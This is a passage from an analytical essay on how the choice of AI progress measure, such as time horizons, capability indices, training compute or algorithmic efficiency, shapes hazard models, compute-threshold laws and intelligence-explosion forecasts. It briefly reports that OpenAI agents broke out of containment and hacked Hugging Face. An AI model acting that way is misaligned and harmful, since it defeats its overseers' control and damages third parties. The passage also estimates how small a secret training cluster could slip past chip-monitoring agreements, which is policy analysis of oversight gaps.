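For transition risk, let the hazard be g(A) × (dA/dt)^ζ, where g(A) covers everything that depends on the level. Substituting for dA/dt gives

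δ = [g(A) ÷ f′(A)^ζ] × (dB/dt)^ζ

The part in brackets is a new function of the level, but the speed exponent is still ζ. At any given level, doubling the speed of A also doubles the speed of B, because f′ depends only on the level. The two models therefore agree on whether acceleration along the same path raises or lowers total risk. The more general condition that 2PM quotes from the revised paper, a hazard "strictly convex in the rate of experimentation", carries over for the same reason. If the hazard curves upwards as A speeds up, it also curves upwards as B speeds up.

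One such rewriting is Trammell and Aschenbrenner's switch from units of technology to percentage increases, which turns A^α × (dA/dt)^ζ into

A^(α+ζ) × [(dA/dt) ÷ A]^ζ

This amounts to using the logarithm of A as the progress variable, because the growth rate of A is the speed of its logarithm. The exponent on speed does not change, but the exponent on the level goes from α to α + ζ. In Jones's Russian roulette model, α = −1 and ζ = 1. Each additional unit of technology then looks less dangerous than the one before in the original form, while each 1% increase looks equally dangerous in the rewritten form, even though the hazard is the same.

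Gan's step hazard is a risk per unit of capability, so it must be converted when the unit changes. Suppose that each index point adds 0.002 to cumulative risk. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. At that rate, each doubling adds 0.01, and a rise of 15 points, or three doublings, adds 0.03 on either scale. The risk added per hour, however, falls as the time horizon grows. Going from one hour to two adds 0.01, going from two to four adds another 0.01, and going from four to eight adds the final 0.01.

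Assumptions about where the danger lies also need converting. Gan, for example, places three quarters of the risk in the upper half of the scale. Squaring every value on that scale turns 0.5 into 0.25, so the equivalent assumption is that three quarters of the risk lies above 0.25. A modeller who squared the scale but still placed three quarters of the risk in the upper half would unintentionally assume that the danger comes later.

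### Forecasts that depend on the scale

Problems arise when a modeller changes the measure but keeps the formula, or chooses a formula because it looks simple in the units being used. The simplest formula makes the hazard proportional to the measure.

Recent trends show how much the choice of scale can matter. METR (2026) estimates that time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. The best index score among reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. With slight rounding, a year of progress means three doublings of the time horizon, or a rise in the index from 150 to 165. This fits the rule of 5 points per doubling, so the two figures can describe the same year.

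If safeguards halve the hazard at any given level of AI every year, a hazard proportional to the time horizon still quadruples each year, because progress multiplies it by 8. A hazard proportional to the index falls by 45% a year, because progress multiplies it by only 1.1. The gap widens as the trends continue. In the table, both models start at a hazard rate of 0.1% a year.

| | Hazard proportional to time horizon | Hazard proportional to index |
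|---|---|---|
| Hazard rate after one year | 0.4% a year | 0.055% a year |
| Hazard rate after five years | about 102% a year | about 0.005% a year |
| Chance of catastrophe within five years | 52% | 0.16% |
| Chance of catastrophe eventually | 100% | 0.17% |

The same history of AI, with the same safeguards, thus gives opposite forecasts. The forecasts differ because the modellers make different assumptions about how danger grows with capability, perhaps without realising it. Before safeguards, the first modeller assumes that each doubling of the time horizon doubles the hazard, while the second assumes that each doubling adds a thirtieth of the starting hazard, because 5 points is a thirtieth of 150. To match the first model, the second would need a hazard that doubles with every 5 index points. Choosing between these assumptions requires evidence about how harm depends on capability, which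 data on the pace of AI cannot provide.

Another defect of the index version is that its zero is arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and Lewis notes that GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an earlier version. Subtracting 135 from every score would be just as legitimate. The same year of progress would then raise the index from 15 to 30, a hazard proportional to the index would double, and safeguards would exactly cancel the increase. Time horizons have a true zero, but the hazard need not be proportional to them and could just as well grow with their square.

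Formulas that use only a growth rate fail in a similar way. A time horizon that doubles every four months has a constant growth rate, so a hazard that depended only on that rate would never change. The index grows by 10% in a year when it rises from 150 to 165, but the same 15-point rise from 300 is only 5% growth. A hazard proportional to the growth rate would therefore halve.

This also limits what we can conclude from the "risk-minimizing technology growth rate" in the 2025 abstract by Trammell and Aschenbrenner. Suppose the safest rate were 3% a year. In their 2024 model with policy, that would mean 3% growth in potential consumption. On the index, 3% growth from 150 would be 4.5 points a year, which is nearly a doubling of the time horizon. If the 3% limit applied to the time horizon itself, progress would almost stop.

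Whether AI progress is accelerating also depends on the scale. Where measure B curves upwards as a function of measure A, steady progress in A appears as acceleration in B, so a straight line on the index corresponds to a steepening curve in time horizon measured in hours. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of the time horizon before testing for acceleration, which makes the trend roughly linear. Otherwise, steady doubling would count as acceleration.

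A sudden break in the rate of progress is more likely than a gradual change to show up on both scales. If a fixed, smooth function f converts measure A into measure B, f′ has nearly the same value just before and just after the break, so if A abruptly moves twice as fast, B does too, on the same date. But Epoch AI found that METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024, six months after a much larger speed-up in Epoch's own index. Either these estimates are rough, or no fixed function connects the two measures. Lewis suspects that changes in the tests may have produced both breaks.

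The choice of scale affects extrapolation, because a straight line on one scale is a curve on another. If a time horizon grew from one hour to eight in a year, extending a straight line in hours gives 15 hours a year later, while extending one in doublings gives 64. The scale also affects how much the choice of threshold matters. According to Lewis, the AI Futures Project has extended the trend for tasks that models complete 80% of the time to lengths of between about 3 and 125 years. That is a fortyfold range, but with a doubling every four months it takes less than two years to cross. Which task length counts as dangerous therefore seems unimportant on a logarithmic chart, but it becomes very important if growth slows to a fixed number of hours a year.

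### When relabelling is harmless

Any result that survives a change of scale from measure A to measure B does so because a fixed rule connects the two. Such a rule requires both measures to rank all models the same way and to change together under every policy, and in practice neither condition holds.

GPT-4o and o3 have about the same pretraining loss but very different index scores, so no function of loss can reproduce the index. A chart of the best models over time can hide this, because if two measures both keep rising, pairing their values on each date gives a curve that looks like a function from one to the other. The problem shows up when one compares models that were developed in different ways.

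A single index leaves out some differences between models. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, one general dimension accounts for most of the variation in the 39 benchmarks behind the index. A second pattern, jokingly named "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models, remains once that dimension is removed. Two models can therefore have equal index scores but different strengths. If one of them is much better at breaking into computer systems, a hazard formula that uses only the index will still treat them as equally dangerous.

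A policy can change the relationship between two measures of progress, even if all past models fit it. For example, a rule that halves the growth of training compute may not halve the rise of a capability index, because algorithms can keep improving. Modellers using compute would then disagree with those using the index about how much the rule had slowed AI, and converting units would not resolve the disagreement.

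## Training compute

Legislators who regulate advanced AI have mostly chosen training compute as their measure. The European Union and California both impose extra duties on developers whose models are trained with more than a fixed number of operations, and several proposed international agreements rely on monitoring the chips used for training. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it had released that year fell below California's threshold, including some that had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities.

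### Counting operations

A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In a dense model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. Each one needs a multiplication and an addition, so reading a token takes about 2 operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about 4 more. For N parameters and D training tokens, this gives

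training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", in which only some parameters work on any given token. N then counts only the active ones. In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread about Anthropic's disclosure, Vladimir Nesov guesses that the company's Opus 4 models might have about 450 billion active parameters and 60 training tokens for each. That makes 27 trillion tokens, and

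6 × 450 billion × 27 trillion ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

Outsiders rarely know N or D, so they often estimate compute from hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the speed of each chip, the training time and the fraction of full speed achieved. The page of the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* includes one such estimate. It assumes 200,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of 2 × 10^15 operations a second, running for three months at 40% of full speed, which gives about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. The estimate supports a guess of about 10^27 FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos. But this method estimates how much compute a company could have used, which may be far more than it did use.

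Operations also differ in numerical precision. An H100 performs about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and on Nvidia's newer Rubin chips the ratio is 4.4, according to Nesov. Two training runs with the same FLOP count can therefore need very different amounts of chip time.

### What the count leaves out

The formula describes pretraining. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem and the developer trains it on the results, so total compute also depends on the number and length of these attempts. A figure for "training compute" may or may not include reinforcement learning. Anthropic's figure does, according to backslashN, who cites a clarification on Twitter by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder.

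A model can also benefit from compute used on other models. Nesov suspects that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from the larger Mythos 5. If so, the compute used for Mythos 5 contributed to Opus 4.8's abilities, but a count of Opus 4.8's own training compute would leave it out.

Failed runs and small experiments are a larger omission. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. A run of 10^26 16-bit operations takes roughly 70 million H100 hours at 40% of full speed. At an assumed $2 an hour, that run costs about $140 million, or about 1.4% of the quarter's spending. The rest goes to serving customers, running experiments and training other models.

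Training compute also excludes the compute a model uses when it runs. Reasoning models often do better when they work on a problem for longer, so the same model can get different scores. In *AI #172*, Mowshowitz quotes the researcher Noam Brown's recommendation that laboratories publish results alongside the tokens, money or time spent on them. Mowshowitz adds that safety testers should keep adding compute until more of it barely helps. A hazard model based only on training compute would assign the same danger to an AI model whether it answered at once or worked for a week.

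### The case for compute

Unlike a capability index, training compute has a true zero, so it is a ratio scale for operations, though not for capability. Measuring it also requires no benchmark, which would have to be replaced once models answered every question correctly.

A developer also knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before starting it, because it has to reserve the chips. A rule based on compute can therefore apply before the model exists, unlike a rule based on tests of dangerous abilities.

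Compute also leaves physical evidence. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the largest AI data centres use nearly a gigawatt of power, enough for about a million American homes, and take about two years to build. Inspectors can count chips and check how long they ran without seeing a model's code or training data. They cannot track algorithms this way, because an algorithm can be stored on a memory stick.

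The scientific argument for compute rests on scaling laws, which relate a model's pretraining loss to the resources used to train it. A common form is

L = E + a/N^p + b/D^q

where L is the loss, E is the error that no amount of training can remove, and a, b, p and q are constants fitted to experiments. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. If p and q are both about 0.3, multiplying compute by ten and splitting the increase evenly between N and D removes about 30% of the avoidable error. Developers can therefore predict the loss of a large run from small ones. For a hazard model, this would make compute a good stand-in for ability, as long as the constants stayed the same. They change when someone finds a better training method.

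### How fast it grows

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. The largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Developers have achieved this growth by using more and better chips and training for longer.

The world's supply of AI chips grows more slowly. The combined computing power of the chips sold each quarter rises about 2.5-fold a year, and Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of the total stock grew 2.6-fold in a year.

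| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per frontier training run | 5× | 5.2 months |
| Cost of a frontier training run | 3.5× | 6.6 months |
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Total computing capacity | 2.6× | 8.7 months |

Over three years, compute per training run would grow 125-fold at the first rate, while the capacity of the chip stock would grow about 18-fold. A hazard model that used the second figure for individual training runs would underestimate their growth by a factor of about seven.

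Training compute cannot grow faster than the supply of chips forever. It can for now because most AI compute probably does not go to the leading laboratories, and Anthropic and OpenAI have been increasing their share. Epoch AI expects that they may hold a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend more closely on chip production. Training runs will also stop getting longer. Their length has grown about 1.4-fold a year, and Epoch AI expects it to reach about nine months around 2027, after which extending runs further makes little economic sense. If nothing made up for that, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold.

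### Thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can argue that its model does not belong in the category, and the Commission can add models below the threshold. More than 30 models exceeded the threshold in May 2026, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), which cites Epoch AI.

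California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, sets its training compute threshold at 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The largest developers of such models must publish their safety frameworks, report certain critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to a summary by the Governor of California (2026). Size is judged by revenue, so a small company can train a model above the threshold without taking on every duty. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

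Developers may exceed either threshold if they accept the duties that come with it, and the law may still not cover everything their models do. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, which is based on the type of incident, not the size of the model.

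Where to set a compute threshold is also disputed. On 30 November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 FLOP, arguing that it could burden smaller developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports him saying that leading models used about 100 times as much compute. Four days later, Anthropic's disclosure showed that many leading models used less than ten times the threshold.

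### Frontier models below 10^26

Kaplan wrote on 4 December that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10^26 operations, and many with "considerably less". These included models that had pushed the frontier. He said public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high, and he credited better algorithms with most of the recent growth in ability.

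Training compute alone fails as a measure of AI progress because it does not always rank models in order of capability. Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Some Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used less than a fifth of that. If the hazard depended only on training compute, these Claude models would be less dangerous than Grok 4, despite being more capable. Rescaling compute cannot fix this, because it would not change the order of the models.

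Anthropic has not said which models used less than 10^26 operations. Nesov points out that "most" could exclude the largest ones, and thinks that Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, used more. He thinks Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably used less, and that Opus 5.0 may have too. If he is right, Anthropic's strongest models still needed a lot of compute, and the disclosure is less dramatic than it first appears. His estimates also show how little outsiders know. He had put the original training of Opus 4 at about 3 × 10^26 8-bit operations, and arrived at 450 billion parameters only when he looked for a smaller figure after the disclosure.

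Errors of this size distort estimates of recent growth much more than estimates of long-run growth. Suppose that outsiders have overestimated the training compute of the newest frontier models fourfold but were right about older ones. Correcting the error would lower estimated growth since 2020 from about fivefold to about fourfold a year, because the error is spread over six years, but it would lower estimated growth over the past year from fivefold to 1.25-fold. In a model of transition risk that uses the logarithm of compute as A and sets ζ to 1, the correction would cut the estimated hazard for that year to about a seventh of its earlier value, even though the AI models would be no less dangerous.

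A Claude model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations does not count as a frontier model under SB 53, however capable it is. Anthropic may still count as a frontier developer because of its larger models, and a model at Nesov's estimate of 7.3 × 10^25 would still be well above the EU threshold. But MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that catch-up algorithmic progress is roughly 16- to 60-fold a year. Even at the lower rate, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 6 × 10^24 a year later, which is below both thresholds.

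California may be moving towards rules that depend less on training compute. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes recommendations, released in November 2026, that would set baseline standards for all AI companies and let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors. Regulators cannot tell from a model's training compute whether a company is using AI in this way.

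### Agreements that depend on watching chips

Many proposals for an international limit on AI would catch cheats by finding and monitoring every large cluster of chips. One of these, Plan A, would also publish advances in algorithms. The reasoning, as the commenter backslashN explains it, is that publication is safe if inspectors are watching every cluster big enough to exploit the advances. If a frontier model takes less compute than people thought, inspectors would also have to monitor smaller clusters, and there are many more of those to find. Another commenter in the thread concludes that secret projects are easier than the plan's designers assumed, and that a pause therefore could not last as long.

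Nesov replies that it depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods made training three times as efficient, a secret project would still need 10^26 operations to match it, and more to match Fable 5.2.

Performing 10^26 operations does not require a very large cluster. About 10,600 H100s could do it in nine months, running at 40% of full speed on 16-bit numbers. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, more than 140 times as much. Inspectors who could find only sites of that size would miss a secret project using 10,600 chips. If training became three times as efficient, the project would need only about 3,500. An agreement whose cluster limit worked at first could therefore fail within a year or two unless its members kept lowering the limit.

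### A first filter and an input to research

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of this, because a threshold doesn't have to measure danger exactly. Regulators can use it to pick out the few models worth testing and spare thousands of small developers the cost. For this purpose, a low threshold is better than a high one, since testing a harmless model wastes some money while missing a dangerous one could be catastrophic. Sacks's objection still applies, because a lower threshold means more small companies have to pay. The EU lets regulators add or remove individual models, which corrects some of the errors, but to do this they need other evidence of what a model can do.

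The other defence is that algorithmic progress itself depends on compute. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers have to test their ideas by training models. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineering at a leading laboratory 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, partly because experiments need compute as well as labour. Some discoveries also work only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a technique that improves efficiency by 10% in a run of 10^20 FLOP and fourfold in a run of 10^25. Someone with a small cluster would gain little from learning about it.

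This defence supports measuring a company's total research compute, which can grow even while the compute used for each released model stays the same. Anthropic already proposes to publish three measures of pace, one of which is how it divides its compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose this division regularly and that independent auditors check it. In its example disclosure, 64% of compute goes to research on making models more capable and 19% to serving customers. Auditors would have to see how the company uses its chips, because the same chips can do either job.

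In a hazard model, research compute would help determine dA/dt, the speed at which AI advances, but not A itself. A laboratory that stopped all its experiments would use no research compute, but it would still have its existing models and the state risk that comes with them.

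## Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Anthropic stayed at the frontier in 2026 with fairly small training runs because it got more ability out of each computing operation. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although better training data may account for more of it than better algorithms. A progress variable that includes algorithmic progress need not rank Grok 4 above the Claude models that overtook it, but nobody knows how fast algorithmic progress is. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's survey for Epoch AI, reports that the error ranges of published estimates for pretraining run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

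### Counting efficiency as extra compute

The efficiency gain of a new training method over an old one is

compute the old method needs ÷ compute the new method uses, at equal performance

A model's effective compute is its training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. For example, a training run of 10^26 FLOP with methods ten times as efficient as those of 2023 has an effective compute of 10^27 FLOP, because a developer using 2023 methods would have needed that much to train an equally capable model.

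The growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency multiply. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the contributions add. Fivefold growth is 2.3 doublings a year and threefold growth is 1.6, which makes 3.9 doublings a year, or one about every three months. On this scale, efficiency accounts for two fifths of the growth. If efficiency grew sixfold a year, it would account for slightly more than half.

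### Estimates from existing models

In 2024, Ho and several colleagues fitted a scaling law to hundreds of language models released between 2012 and 2023. They assumed that parameters and training data became more useful at a steady exponential rate, and estimated the rate that best fit the models' results. They found that efficiency doubled about every eight months, or nearly tripled each year.

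The formula assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. But a laboratory with a lot of compute may also have better methods, and the fit can then attribute the effect of one to the other. Ho concedes that this could be a serious flaw. One critic, Parker Whitfill, calculated that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the published rate.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced loss with the kind of score behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They describe a model's score, C, as

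C = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is how much a given increase in compute raises the score, and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, using three generations of its Llama family. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

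The estimated efficiency gain depends almost entirely on k. It is about fourfold a year with the Llama 2 models and about twentyfold with the Llama 3.1 models, because k is smaller for Llama 3.1. A smaller k means that extra compute improves models less, so better methods must explain more of the progress. With only four models in each generation, the full range of uncertainty runs from no gain to fiftyfold.

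Estimates are higher still when they track how much less compute later models need to match an existing one, as MIRI's 16- to 60-fold estimate does. Part of the reason is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute. Distillation doesn't produce a model better than the best teacher. Small samples can also produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute, which works out to an efficiency gain of more than 200-million-fold a year.

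Several rougher figures fall between threefold and tenfold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists three sources that put the gain at three- to fourfold, one of which is a guess by Amodei. Ho guesses tenfold for all of training, including reinforcement learning, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. None of the estimates he collected fully covers the later stages of training, because developers publish little about the compute they use there.

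### Gains that depend on the task

An efficiency gain is only defined for a particular measure of performance, and changing the measure can change the result. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren (2025) suspects that Llama 2 knows far more about obscure forum posts from 2008 than the much newer Qwen3. If so, newer methods would look less efficient on a test of such knowledge. Developers don't care about this test, so they have chosen data for the skills they do want, including by paying companies to label examples.

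If most of the efficiency gain comes from data aimed at particular tasks, the gain may be much larger for coding than for skills that developers neglect. A hazard model would ideally use the gain on dangerous tasks, such as finding flaws in software, but all the main estimates use general benchmarks or loss.

### Gains that grow with scale

Effective compute is simplest when a new method saves the same fraction of compute in every run, but many methods don't. In Davidson's invented example, mixture of experts gives a 1.1× gain in a small run and a 4× gain in a large one. If researchers discover it while runs are small, and developers then spend years building bigger clusters, the measured gain rises towards 4× and the single discovery looks like a series of them.

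In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models, none with more than 29 million parameters. They first changed one component at a time, such as the optimiser, and measured how much compute the model needed to reach a fixed loss. Most changes improved efficiency by less than 2×. Together, the changes made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading design before 2017, but multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times. Multiplying gains from separate papers can therefore exaggerate the total.

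They then trained both designs at a range of sizes. To reach an easy loss target, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models. For a harder target, it needed 29 times as much. A Transformer stripped of most improvements made since 2017 lagged behind the modern one by about the same factor at every size. The advantage of switching to Transformers therefore grew with the size of the training run, while the advantage from later improvements stayed about the same.

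Gundlach and colleagues also calculated the effect of a change in how developers divide compute between model size and data. A 2020 paper led by Kaplan had recommended putting relatively little of any extra compute into data. Work published in 2022 showed that the two should grow equally, and the benefit of this correction also increases with scale. Extrapolating to a typical large run in 2023, of about 10^22 FLOP, they arrive at these gains over the LSTM:

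- 352× from switching to Transformers
- 3.7× from the better division of compute
- 2.6× from everything else they counted

The product is about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes that depend on size account for 88% of it. In a run of only 10^16 FLOP, the total gain over the same period might be 20×.

The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, so the extrapolation covers about five powers of ten. The two big changes still account for most of the total if the measured difference in slope is wrong by a quarter, but nobody has checked that the slopes stay the same at larger sizes. The experiments also left out improvements in data and everything after 2023, including the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach) later estimated progress at about 1.6-fold a year when the data and model size stay fixed.

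Scale doesn't seem to explain all recent progress. Ho points out that models improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the likelier cause. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's disclosure, Kaplan expects that a developer with no limits on its research could stay at the frontier without any training run exceeding 10^26 FLOP. This seems to conflict with the idea that efficiency gains will run out unless runs keep growing. But some of Anthropic's success with small models could also come from distilling larger ones.

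### Two calculations of the same year

Davidson shows how the choice of method affects a single year's figure. In another invented example, a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP, and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and better algorithms. To match the 2026 model with the 2025 algorithms, it would need 10^26 FLOP. The efficiency gain is

10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^25) ≈ 3.3

Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside AI companies come from calculations like this one. It correctly describes what happened, but some of the gain appeared only because the company tripled its compute. To find out what the new algorithms are worth without more compute, the company should train them with the 2025 budget of 10^25 FLOP. Suppose that the old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the result. The gain is then

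(2.5 × 10^25) ÷ 10^25 = 2.5

The difference is modest because the company compares algorithms only a year apart, and compute grows only threefold in that time. Over longer periods the difference is much larger. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, using figures from an earlier version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues, gives an efficiency gain of 21,400× from 2017 to 2025 along the actual path of compute, but 155× with compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP. At fixed compute, efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead of every 7, and almost all of the 155× gain comes from the switch to Transformers.

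The measured growth rate also depends on which older method is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer that trains ever larger mixture-of-experts models without inventing anything new. Compared with LSTMs, its efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year. Compared with ordinary Transformers, its efficiency stays at 2×, so the growth rate is zero. Forethought doubts that the gain is constant at 2×, because other researchers have estimated gains of 7× to 20× from mixtures of experts and found that they increase with scale. That would make the second growth rate positive too, though the two comparisons would still give different rates.

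### When research speeds itself up

These differences matter most in models of what happens once AI does AI research. A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration in which better AI produces better algorithms, and those produce better AI, without any additional chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued that such feedback could overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Many models decide the question with a single ratio:

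r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

With both rates in doublings per year, an r of 2 means that doubling all the research done so far doubles efficiency twice. Suppose that AI systems do all the research, and that doubling efficiency doubles the amount of research they do per month. If r is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as long as the one before, so progress keeps slowing. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is 2, each takes about 70% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of six months, infinitely many doublings would then occur in less than two years, so some limit outside the model would have to stop the growth.

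The choice of efficiency estimate can decide which side of 1 the ratio falls on. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which research inputs equal labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. For illustration, let labour double every year and research compute quadruple. Inputs then grow by 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 2 = 1.45 doublings a year, and the estimates give these ratios:

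| Efficiency estimate | Gain per year | Doublings per year | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, fixed data and model size | 1.6× | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated | 2.1× | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Davidson's example, fixed compute | 2.5× | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Ho's 2024 paper, rounded | 3× | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Davidson's example, growing compute | 3.3× | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Ho and colleagues, benchmarks | 6× | 2.6 | 1.8 |
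| Ho's guess for Epoch AI | 10× | 3.3 | 2.3 |

During a software intelligence explosion, compute would stay almost constant, so the fixed-compute figure is the right one. Davidson considers the correction small, and in his example it lowers r by about a quarter. With these inputs, a reduction of that size is enough to change the projected outcome from accelerating progress to progress that slows down.

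The threshold of r = 1 assumes that better efficiency increases every research input, for instance by reducing the compute each experiment needs as well as making AI researchers more numerous. If it increased only labour, the exponent of 0.55 would weaken the feedback, and r would have to exceed 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8, which is slightly above the benchmark estimate.

GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) uses a fuller model but is just as inconclusive about whether an intelligence explosion would occur. It separates efficiency from capability, which determines how many research tasks AI can do at all. In this model, an explosion requires both to improve fast enough. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, an explosion occurred 49% of the time. Uncertainty about efficiency alone accounted for 45% of the uncertainty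 in the result.

The latest evidence from inside a laboratory has moved Davidson slightly towards expecting an explosion. Davidson (2026) notes in *Updates from METR report* that additional AI labour had already roughly doubled the pace of research at Anthropic without running short of compute. METR also foresaw no bottlenecks. Davidson still thinks a bottleneck could appear later if new algorithms only work in larger runs. Even without an explosion, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast.

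In a hazard model where A is the logarithm of effective compute, an explosion is a spike in dA/dt. Its effect on total risk depends on the speed exponent ζ and on whether safeguards keep up. A modeller who takes the 1.6-fold estimate and one who takes the tenfold estimate would disagree about whether the spike happens, even if they agreed about how dangerous AI is.

### Effective compute as a progress variable

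Researchers calculate effective compute from performance, although it looks like a measure of inputs. In the formula Ho and colleagues use, the logarithm of effective compute is the capability score divided by a constant k, plus another constant. Switching from the score to effective compute therefore only changes the scale, so it gives a hazard model no new information. Any fault in the benchmarks behind the score also affects effective compute.

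Effective compute has the advantage of being less sensitive to bad data about training runs than its two components are. In the same study, frontier scores rose by about 0.55 a year, which with k at 0.168 means that effective compute grew about 26-fold a year. If training compute grew fivefold, efficiency must have grown about fivefold too, but if training compute grew only 1.25-fold, efficiency must have grown 21-fold. As long as k is right, an error in the figure for training compute changes how much of the growth is attributed to chips and how much to algorithms, but not the total. Kaplan's disclosure should thus change estimates of efficiency far more than estimates of effective compute.

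Growth in compute and growth in algorithmic efficiency aren't independent. If bigger training runs make new methods more valuable, slower growth in compute also slows growth in efficiency. A modeller who halves the growth rate of compute but leaves that of efficiency unchanged will then overestimate future progress.

Efficiency gains also make existing abilities cheaper to reproduce, which can raise the hazard even if the best models stop improving. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, matching a training run that costs $140 million today would cost about $4 million in two years, which many more groups could afford. If the gains depend on scale, costs would fall more slowly for small developers, because they would get less from each new method. A hazard model that tracks only the leading AI model's effective compute would leave out the danger from this wider access.

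Outsiders have little chance of measuring any of this at the frontier, because they would need a company's scaling curves for its old and new methods, and those curves reveal how good its research is. Anthropic withheld most of METR's best evidence for that reason, and METR adds that even people who could see the withheld evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. Davidson wants companies to publish the figures behind both of his calculations. In his example, getting the missing figure would take one extra training run, with a third of the compute the company had already spent on its 2026 model.

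## Pretraining loss

Researchers infer effective compute from how well models perform, so a modeller could use performance directly. Pretraining loss is the earliest performance measure available. A developer can calculate it as soon as pretraining ends, before training the model to follow instructions. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that the whole industry should track pretraining loss. Anthropic replied with examples in which the model with the lower loss was less capable.

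### Scoring a prediction

As a language model reads a text, it gives every possible next token a probability. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates the scoring with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester shows the model "I really like", looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The average over all the tokens is the cross-entropy loss. Suppose that a model gave the correct tokens these probabilities:

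| Token | Probability | −ln(probability) |
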